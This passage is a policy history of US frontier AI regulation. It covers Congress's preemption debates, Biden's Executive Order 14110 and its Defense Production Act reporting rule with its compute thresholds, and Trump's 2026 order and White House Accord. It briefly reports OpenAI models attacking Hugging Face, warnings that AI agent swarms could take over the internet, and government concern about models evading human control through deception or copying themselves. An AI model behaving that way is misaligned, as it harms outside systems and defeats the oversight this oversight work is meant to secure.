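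House Democrats were divided too. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), some favored compromise while others wanted sweeping rules, and a leading Democrat undercut the draft within a week of its release. By September, however, the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI. Trahan said her bill should "just be the start".

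The Senate negotiators were considering a narrower preemption draft that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on certain risks from AI models, such as help with designing nuclear or biological weapons. On September 16, a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards, independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups said they did not want Congress to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

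Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, took the opposite position for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argued that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of rules had proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies. Cruz also wanted a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork".

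The effect of preemption would depend largely on how strong the federal standard was. If it were at least as strict as California's law and a capable agency enforced it, separate state laws would add cost but little safety. If it were weaker, or if the administration did not enforce it, preemption could leave developers with fewer real duties than before. A three-year limit lowers that risk, but three years is a long time in AI. The coalition could also reject a weak deal without losing the state laws.

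This dispute cannot explain why Congress failed to act in 2023, since no state had a frontier safety law then.

### The midterms and the next Congress

As the Senate began its last week before the elections, AI safety legislation looked unlikely to advance. The only AI measure with a plausible chance was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Democrats then won control of Congress, starting in January 2027. On December 4, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that they were arguing that the speed of AI development demanded action. No frontier AI bill had become law by then.

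Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3 will expire. Cantwell may regain the chair of the Commerce Committee, which would remove one obstacle to her plan. If every senator votes, Senate Democrats will need four Republican votes to end a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules, because the Trump administration has said it wants to regulate AI as little as possible.

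## Executive Order 14110, from drafting to rescission

The White House announced in July 2023 that it was preparing an executive order on AI, almost two months before the first of Schumer's forums. President Biden signed it on October 30, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Trump later also took the executive route, with an order on frontier models in June 2026 and a voluntary agreement with six companies that September.

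### The companies' promises in 2023

On April 4, 2023, a reporter asked Biden whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," he said. "It could be." On May 4, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. Biden dropped in and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". Harris said afterward that the administration was ready to advance new regulations and support new laws.

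The talks led to a set of voluntary commitments, which Biden announced on July 21 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to:

- test new models before release, partly with outside experts;
- share information about dangers with the government and one another;
- guard unreleased model weights against theft;
- make it easier for outsiders to report flaws;
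- publish what each model could and could not do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

The testing promise addressed catastrophic risk directly by having companies check whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. But the promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, so OpenAI did not have to do anything new about GPT-4.

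O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company for deceiving consumers if it breaks a public promise, but many of these promises were too vague to make that easy.

On September 12 the White House (2023) announced that eight more companies had signed up: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

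### Who wrote the order and what worried them

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, oversaw the drafting. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the Office of Science and Technology Policy, were also closely involved. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had ruled out working "at a normal government pace".

Some of the people who helped officials draft the order were worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Politico reported in December 2023 that staff of the RAND Corporation had helped with the drafting, including its president, Jason Matheny, who had left the Biden White House in 2022. RAND had received more than $15 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on those risks. Critics thought this gave a small group of donors too much influence.

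Biden seems to have had several worries about AI. Reed told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned how software could clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, and Reed said it gave Biden more to worry about.

Harris gave the fullest public statement of the administration's view in London on November 1, two days after the signing. She said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. She argued that people should also use the word "existential" for smaller disasters, such as an elderly patient losing his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. She did not want the largest dangers to crowd out the rest. By contrast, the Obama White House had concluded in 2016 that fears of superintelligence should have little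 effect on policy.

### Did Biden act because Congress had failed?

The dates do not support the common account that Biden turned to the order after Congress failed to legislate. The White House said in July that an order was coming, before any of the forums had met. When Biden signed it, two of the nine forums had taken place, and no one had yet introduced the Thune–Klobuchar bill, the Cantwell–Young bill, or any bill based on the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework.

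The White House also presented the order as a complement to legislation. In July it promised to pursue a bipartisan law alongside the order. At the signing Biden said that Congress still needed to act, and the next day he met Schumer and the other three hosts of the forums. Schumer agreed that executive orders were limited and that the real answer was legislation.

A weaker version of the common account is more plausible, in which officials may have expected Congress to be slow and decided not to wait. They had good reason to expect delay, since Congress had debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, and the White House asked for it again on the day Biden signed the order. In the order, the administration gave a different reason for urgency, "the rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing". That would have justified moving quickly even if Congress had been cooperative,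 since major bills usually take months to pass.

The order also shaped what Congress did next. In London, Harris announced the AI Safety Institute as part of the administration's wider AI plans, which gave Cantwell and Young an institution to make permanent. But by acting before Congress, the administration also gave opponents such as Ted Cruz a policy to attack that was associated with a Democratic president.

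### What the order covered

Order 14110 covered much more than catastrophic risk. Most of its parts followed eight principles that Biden set out: safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and cooperation with other countries. It included instructions on visas for AI experts, guidance for patent examiners, and competitions to improve veterans' health care. Section 4, on safety and security, filled about nine of the first 35 pages of the official text. That section also covered faked images and the release of government data, so catastrophic risk accounted for less than a quarter of the order.

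The central concept was the "dual-use foundation model". Under the order's definition, such a model:

- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning that it finds patterns without people labeling each example;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers;
- is useful in a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could do so after easy modification.

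Biden gave three examples of such tasks. The first was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. The third was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

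The third example, loss of control, is the most striking because neither Vought's guidance nor the 2022 catastrophic-risk act had covered it. Biden's order named it in the same sentence as nuclear weapons. The order also closed an obvious loophole by including models in the definition even if their developers had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

The definition mattered most for the reporting requirement in Section 4.2, which relied on the Defense Production Act and was the order's only direct demand on developers. The rest of Section 4 mainly assigned work to federal agencies.

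Executive Order 14110 gave the secretary of homeland security 180 days to assess whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction and to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" the models that might. It also required the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

Biden also wanted to make it harder to turn a dangerous design into a real pathogen. Laboratories often order custom DNA from suppliers, and an attacker might do the same. He directed the White House science office to write a framework for suppliers to screen customers and the sequences they requested. Agencies that fund biology research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it. This could put pressure on DNA companies without regulating them directly, although a supplier with no federally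 funded customers could ignore the framework.

To address cyberattacks, the order required the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security each to run a trial of AI tools for finding and fixing flaws in government software. Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, had to report every year on how AI might make those systems more vulnerable. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 for the authority to do this.

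The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on generative AI, guidelines for secure software development, and procedures for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous abilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, had to build its own tests for nuclear, biological and chemical hazards. Biden asked for tools that could handle "near-term extrapolations" of AI's abilities, so that the tests would not be outdated by the time they were ready.

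### What Biden could not do without Congress

Without a statute, Biden could not introduce licenses, new fines or new rights to sue, which were the core of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. He could ask the secretary of homeland security to recommend forms of regulation, but adopting the stronger ones would probably have required Congress. NIST could publish testing guidelines, but companies did not have to follow them.

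Biden also had limited power over some of the most relevant regulators. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent commissions, whose members do not take day-to-day direction from the White House. He therefore "encouraged" the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers to protect competition in AI, and the Federal Communications Commission to look at AI-generated robocalls.

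The Biden administration also made several of the order's tasks subject to "available appropriations", so agencies had to pay for them from whatever Congress had already provided. NIST had the largest share of the technical work. In March 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute while cutting NIST's total budget by about a tenth. The models the institute was meant to examine cost far more than that to train, and it relied on the companies to give it access voluntarily.

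### How agencies met the deadlines

Biden gave nearly every task a deadline, usually between 45 days and a year after the signing. Agencies met most of the important early deadlines or missed them by days.

| Task | Due in 2024 | What agencies delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the government's own use of AI | March 28 | Issued the same day |
| Framework for screening DNA orders | April 27 | Published April 29 |
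| Report on AI and weapons of mass destruction | April 27 | Finished in April, published in June |
| NIST guidance on generative AI | July 26 | Published the same day |
| NIST guidelines for developers of dual-use models | July 26 | A draft on misuse, open for public comment |
| Report on models with publicly available weights | July 26 | Published July 30 |
| Proposed national security memorandum | July 26 | Biden signed the final version October 24 |

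On the day the 270-day tasks fell due, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that agencies had completed all of them on schedule. It also announced that Apple had joined the voluntary commitments. The White House said the government had hired more than 200 people so far in a campaign to recruit AI experts.

These were the administration's claims about its own work, and its use of "completed" could be generous. NIST's guidelines on preventing misuse of dual-use models, arguably its most relevant task for catastrophic risk, were still a draft. The Government Accountability Office checked 13 requirements on management and hiring and found that agencies had met them all, but it did not test whether the safety provisions had improved safety.

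Agencies also found it easier to meet deadlines for reports than for binding rules. The Commerce Department proposed the cloud rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. The Department of Homeland Security published safety guidelines for critical infrastructure in April 2024, and the order gave officials 240 days from then to take steps toward making parts of them mandatory. That period ended in late December, less than four weeks before Trump's inauguration.

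In its report on models with public weights, the Commerce Department's telecommunications office advised the government to monitor these models but not to restrict them yet. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model once its weights are public, but the office did not think the evidence of danger was strong enough to outweigh the benefits to research and competition.

The national security memorandum covered military and intelligence uses, which the order had mostly left out. Its full title, as given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, refers to American leadership in AI, the use of AI for national security, and the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of AI. The memorandum also made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models.

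### The rescission and what survived it

The Republican platform for the 2024 election called Biden's order "dangerous" and promised to repeal it. Trump did so within hours of taking office, through Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders at once. As a result, the AI order was not debated separately, and no one tried to save its less controversial parts.

Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, *AI Action Plan hearing charter*, 2026). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI.

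Revoking an order ends its instructions but does not undo everything agencies have done in response. A good deal outlasted it in some form:

- NIST's guidance remained available for companies to use voluntarily.
- The AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on the government's own use of AI, but kept chief AI officers and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses.
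- In May 2025 Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the DNA screening framework, not to abandon screening.
- The National Academies published their biosecurity study in March 2025, two months after the order that had prompted it was gone.

The voluntary commitments were promises by companies, so Trump's order did not cancel them. His administration also made use of the institute's testing agreements. In May 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that the government would evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Officials said these partnerships were based on Biden-era agreements that the Trump administration had renegotiated. The renamed center would lead the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

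Most of the measures that survived the rescission had a basis other than Biden's order, such as an agency's existing powers or a company's consent. They also relied mostly on developers' cooperation. The order's compulsory reporting requirement was the exception, and it lost the president's support on Trump's first day in office.

### Trump's Order 14409

By spring 2026 the administration was under pressure to do more. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and had restricted access to it. In *White House working group on AI*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Hardin (2026) called the model a "wakeup call" that could have wreaked havoc on the internet. The institute's Anthony Aguirre thought the White House's interest in testing models before release showed that it no longer trusted large companies to regulate themselves.

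Trump nearly signed an order in May. The White House pulled the draft on May 21 after he reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against China, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The draft would have asked developers to share certain models up to 90 days before release, and the version he signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days.

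To set up the review, the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could ask whether a model under development qualified, and could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure could fix flaws before attackers learned to exploit them.

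All of this was voluntary for developers. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order should be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause reassured companies but had only a modest legal effect, because Trump, like Biden, would have needed a statute to impose general licensing anyway. The clause does not stop Congress from passing such a statute.

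Trump's order was narrower than Biden's. It invited developers to take part rather than requiring them to report, and it defined a covered model only by its cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen or evade human control would not qualify on those grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a shift in focus from the safety of AI systems to protection against outside threats. But Trump went further than Biden in arranging for the government itself to examine unreleased models, since Biden's reporting requirement relied on the results of companies' own tests.

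There were gaps even within cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss dangers if major developers stayed out, if the government drew the definition too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short. Like Biden, Trump relied on existing money. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse it was supposed to set up for sharing information about software flaws.

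The word "voluntary" also needs some qualification. Arnold & Porter noted that the order does not say what happens to a company that refuses, which leaves agencies free to create incentives. The administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer that knows the government might do this has a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the order says about licenses.

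Outsiders could not easily judge how the system was working. On September 9 a group of organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they thanked the administration for its efforts but objected to a confidential process for reviewing frontier models.

### The White House Accord and Trump's statements that autumn

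The pressure grew after OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei called for slower development and warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman also supported slowing down, and the companies were now asking for government help even though they stood to lose money from a slower pace.

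On September 13, Trump acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but offered no specifics, and blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Boak (2026) reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*. He also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

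Two weeks later he signed a safety agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, takes its name from the term Trump had adopted for AI. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with him. All of these companies except xAI had also joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) described four layers of control that companies should put in place:

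1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the other three.

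The Accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who should check a company's work. It also brings back the biological and chemical risks that Trump had left out of the June order. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the agreement creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into laws or regulations might eventually make sense.

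Amodei told reporters that the deal was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the deal as self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of safety failures so far. On the same day, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology.

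On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). By early November his tone had softened, and *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (Reuters, 2026) described him as open to some limits.

No single belief about AI risk easily explains all of this. Trump's mockery in mid-September suggests disbelief, but he had already ordered classified testing of frontier models, which makes little sense if the danger is entirely imaginary. He may have accepted the risk of cyberattacks while rejecting talk of human extinction. He may also have changed his mind, or objected mainly to rules that could slow American companies. Several bills before Congress would have given his administration stronger powers, so Congress was not forcing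 him to rely on voluntary measures.

The task force met the companies on December 3 to set dates. According to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. The Accord itself provides no penalty for a company that misses these dates.

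## The Defense Production Act reporting requirement

In Section 4.2 of his order, Biden told the secretary of commerce to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters. The Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed permanent quarterly reporting that September. Companies answered the survey, but the quarterly reporting never began.

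### Who had to report, and on what

Biden gave the department 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring information.

The main duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, the broadly capable and possibly dangerous models that the order defined. The words "intent" and "potential" were important, because nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. Biden wanted the government to hear about a large training run while it was still a plan. The companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" about:

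- their current and planned work on training such models, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company kept them secure;
- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make them safer.

The tests were supposed to follow guidance from NIST. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, copy or spread itself, or make it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons.

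The Biden administration required companies to report their test results but did not clearly require them to run tests, so a careless developer might have had less to disclose than a careful one.

A second duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. This covered cloud companies that rent out chips but train no large models themselves. It would also have given officials a rough check on developers, since training a frontier model requires access to a great many chips.

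Section 4.2 gave the government no power to block a training run or a model's release. A company that reported a planned training run did not have to wait for approval, and it could release a model even after reporting an alarming test result. Officials who learned of a danger this way would have had to find another legal power to act, or persuade the company to hold back.

### The thresholds

Biden told the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for which models and clusters were covered, and to update them regularly, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the director of national intelligence. Until the department set those conditions, default figures applied.

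| What a company had | Default threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| An AI model of any kind | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with the machines in one data center and linked at more than 100 gigabits per second |

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. For language models, researchers usually estimate the total with a simple approximation:

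training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25, operations. That is 10 percent below the threshold, so the developer would not have to report the model. With about 16.7 trillion tokens, the same model would reach the threshold, but the two versions would probably have nearly the same abilities, including dangerous ones. Any numerical cutoff creates cases like this, and a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could plan its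 training run to finish just below the threshold.

The figure also depends on how a company counts operations. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, which could count as one operation or two. Counting it as one would halve the estimate for the example, to 4.5 × 10^25. Biden's order did not specify which count to use, but the Commerce Department's later proposal counted the step as two operations.

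The biological threshold was a thousand times lower. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of DNA or protein sequences would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, enough to trigger the reporting requirement. Biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, but a good one might be more directly useful for designing a pathogen, which is presumably why officials set a separate threshold.

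The threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, is roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Training runs achieve well under the theoretical maximum, but companies can also run them for longer. A cluster a quarter of that size, running at 40 percent of its maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about 116 days. A company could therefore train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report, and the government would learn of it only through the developer's duty to report the model.

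These thresholds were high for their time. The Commerce Department wrote in September 2024 that the training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" (Federal Register, 2024). It estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Like the voluntary commitments of July 2023, the requirement targeted the next generation of models rather than GPT-4.

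Computation is an imperfect measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. A fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year, while also covering some large but harmless ones. However, a company can calculate how much computation it will use before training starts. Tests for dangerous abilities require an existing model, so the government would not have learned about training plans from a rule based only on those tests.

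### Section 705 and its usual use

Biden cited the Defense Production Act without naming the provision he was using. In a 2024 paper for the Institute for Law & AI, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues identified it as Section 705. The order's phrase "information, reports, or records" closely follows that section's wording, and the Commerce Department confirmed the connection in its September 2024 notice.

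Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," for enforcing or administering the Act. Congress specified that this power includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. In 2012 President Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that later wrote the chip export controls.

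Companies cannot lawfully ignore such a request. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists the maximum fine as $10,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But federal courts can also order a company to comply, as Baker explained in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

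The bureau has mostly used Section 705 for "industrial base assessments". Another agency, often the Pentagon, asks for a study of an industry it depends on, and the bureau sends companies an electronic questionnaire about topics such as employment, research, suppliers, customers, finances and data security. Past studies have covered rare earth elements, underwater acoustics, satellite imagery and the supply chain for the C-17, a military transport plane. Officials use the answers to spot problems such as a part that only one struggling company still makes.

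Each of these studies described an industry at one point in time. Biden's requirement had no end date, which Bullock and colleagues thought unusual. They contrasted the "snapshots" from earlier studies with a "semipermanent" institution for gathering information. The companies also differed from those studied before. Baker had pointed out in 2021 that many AI companies were not part of the Cold War defense establishment, and expected "challenge and controversy" if the government applied Section 705 to them.

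Section 705 can only force a company to answer questions and open its records. It is much milder than Title I of the same Act, which lets the president allocate scarce materials and services and make companies put defense contracts ahead of other work. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use Title I to make Anthropic supply its AI on terms the company had refused.

### What companies reported in 2024

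The bureau issued its mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. It went to companies that officials had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. On the same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the department was requiring companies to tell it "every time they train a new large language model" and to share their safety data, which made the survey sound more like an ongoing requirement than a one-time questionnaire.

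Bullock and colleagues found in July 2024 that the department had still published no further details of the requirement, no proposed rule and no formal notice. They had to rely on the order's text, Raimondo's remarks and some social media posts.

In its September notice in the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had collected information through the survey, and it referred to "companies that completed the survey". The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called this a "pilot survey". So the government did use the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report to it, at least once.

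The bureau did not say which or how many companies had answered, or what they had told it. Under Section 705, officials must keep such answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. Confidentiality made it easier for companies to be candid about their security and their unreleased models. It also prevents outsiders from knowing whether any company reported a dangerous test result or whether officials acted on the answers. Few if any models had crossed the threshold by then, so much of the information may have been about plans.

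### The proposed rule of September 2024

On September 9, 2024, the bureau announced a proposal to replace the survey with regular reports. Every three months, a company would have had to email the bureau if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above the cluster threshold, or planning to do either in the next six months.

The email was only the first step:

1. The bureau would send the company detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
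2. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them.
3. If officials needed anything clarified, the company would have seven days to reply, though it could ask for more time.
4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter. After seven such quarters in a row, it could stop until it had something to report.

The questions would have covered the three subjects in Biden's order and a fourth that the bureau added, "other information" about the safety and reliability of the models or about risks to national security. The notice listed this as a requirement of Section 4.2, but the order does not contain it. The addition would have let officials ask about dangers that nobody had thought of in 2023. It would also have left companies less certain about what the government might demand.

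The bureau also raised the networking speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data center, so a company could not have avoided reporting simply by splitting a fast cluster between neighboring buildings. It specified that companies should calculate a cluster's computing power without "sparsity", a shortcut that lets chips skip some of the arithmetic. Chipmakers sometimes use sparsity to advertise higher speeds. Companies would have answered a separate survey about biological models.

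"Training" included the later stages in which developers refine a model, for example with human feedback. A company that used fewer than 10^26 operations in the first stage therefore still had to count the operations it used in later stages.

The bureau estimated that the rule would take newly covered companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. Even if the estimate was several times too low, the work would have been a small expense for a company that could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

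Companies and the public had until October 11 to comment, less than four weeks before the election that returned Trump to office. The bureau did not finish the rule before Biden left office, and it does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn it since. When Trump revoked the order, he removed the instruction behind the rule and one of the two executive orders the bureau had cited as its authority. He did not change Section 705 or Obama's delegation of it by doing so, and the bureau could therefore have kept surveying AI companies if the new administration had wanted it to.

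### The legal dispute

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups argued that the Defense Production Act did not authorize the reporting requirement. Twenty states, including Utah, Texas and Florida, filed comments with NIST on February 2, 2024. According to Bullock and colleagues, two of the critics' main arguments were that the Act concerns production, "not restriction", and that AI did not present a national emergency. Both arguments had appeared in Politico in January 2024.

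Bullock and colleagues considered both arguments "legally dubious". On the second, they pointed out that Section 705 does not mention an emergency. At most, a court might require the information to be relevant to "national defense". Congress has repeatedly expanded that term since 1950, and it now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. In February 2022 the White House's science council had also listed "next-generation AI" and "safe and/or secure AI" among technologies that could be significant to national security.

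A bill to renew the Act gives some support to this reading. According to the Congressional Research Service, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would let presidents use the priority powers in Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Its sponsors would have little reason to add that condition if the current Act already had it. The bill's changes to Section 705 concern fines and personal data.

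The argument about production is harder to dismiss, because Congress did write the Act to get things made. Bullock and colleagues replied that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as molding the parts. They noted that more than ten pages of the bureau's 2018 study of the C-17 covered what suppliers paid for physical security and cybersecurity. Questions about how a company guards its model weights are fairly similar.

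The argument also fits Section 4.2 poorly, because the section required companies to file reports but did not restrict which models they could train or release. Critics had more reason to worry that officials, once they had a list of dangerous models, might look for ways to limit them.

The bureau seems to have written the proposed rule with these objections in mind, because it tied almost every question to the needs of the defense industry. It argued that manufacturers were already putting AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, so the government had to know whether American companies were building enough advanced models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The bureau added that the government might need to "stimulate development" of certain models.

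This reasoning works well for reliability and security, but it is more strained for tests of whether a model can copy itself or help a terrorist obtain a biological weapon. The bureau argued that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use AI in these ways. That is plausible but roundabout, because the rule's main purpose, judging by the rest of Section 4, was to protect the public from dangerous models. Officials had to argue this way because the statute they were using was about industry and defense.

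Bullock and colleagues conceded that the critics had a point about executive overreach. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush warned that using Section 705 in peacetime to collect data on American industry would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. Although a president's remark on signing a bill does not bind later presidents or the courts, they thought it helped show that Biden's "aggressive use" of the section and the lack of an end date were historically unusual.

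A challenger could also have invoked the major questions doctrine and argued that Congress had never clearly authorized the requirement. No president had used Section 705 to require continuing reports from a civilian industry, and courts can count such novelty against the government. But judges have applied the doctrine to measures affecting large parts of the economy. This requirement applied to 15 companies at most, and those companies only had to provide information, so the challenge would have been weak. A licensing system based on the Act would have been much more vulnerable to such a challenge. Bullock and colleagues concluded that existing laws could not support a full licensing system for frontier AI, and that presidents should not normally create one without Congress.

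Nobody had challenged the requirement in court when their analysis appeared in July 2024. Older cases offered little guidance. Baker found a "surprising lack of litigation" under the Act outside reviews of foreign investment, and most of the leading cases dated from the 1950s. Companies may have seen little reason to sue over a confidential survey, especially since several had already promised the White House to share information about dangers. Trump then revoked the order before the bureau had a final rule to challenge, so the legal question remains open.

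### The power before 2023

Biden's officials could send the survey without a new statute, and earlier administrations could have done the same. The Commerce Department published a "Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector" in August 1994, almost three decades before the order. Baker and Bullock et al. both described it as the bureau's last known study of the AI industry. The bureau could have kept a later study confidential, as Baker noted, but nothing indicates that it did.

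In April 2021, two and a half years before the order, Baker proposed using Section 705 on AI again. The brief called the section's authority "strong" and its wording clear. Baker thought the government could use the section to collect information about AI research and to forecast milestones and "pending breakout moments". Officials in 2016 had wanted agencies to watch for milestones toward general AI, and companies' training plans would have been much better evidence of those milestones than published papers.

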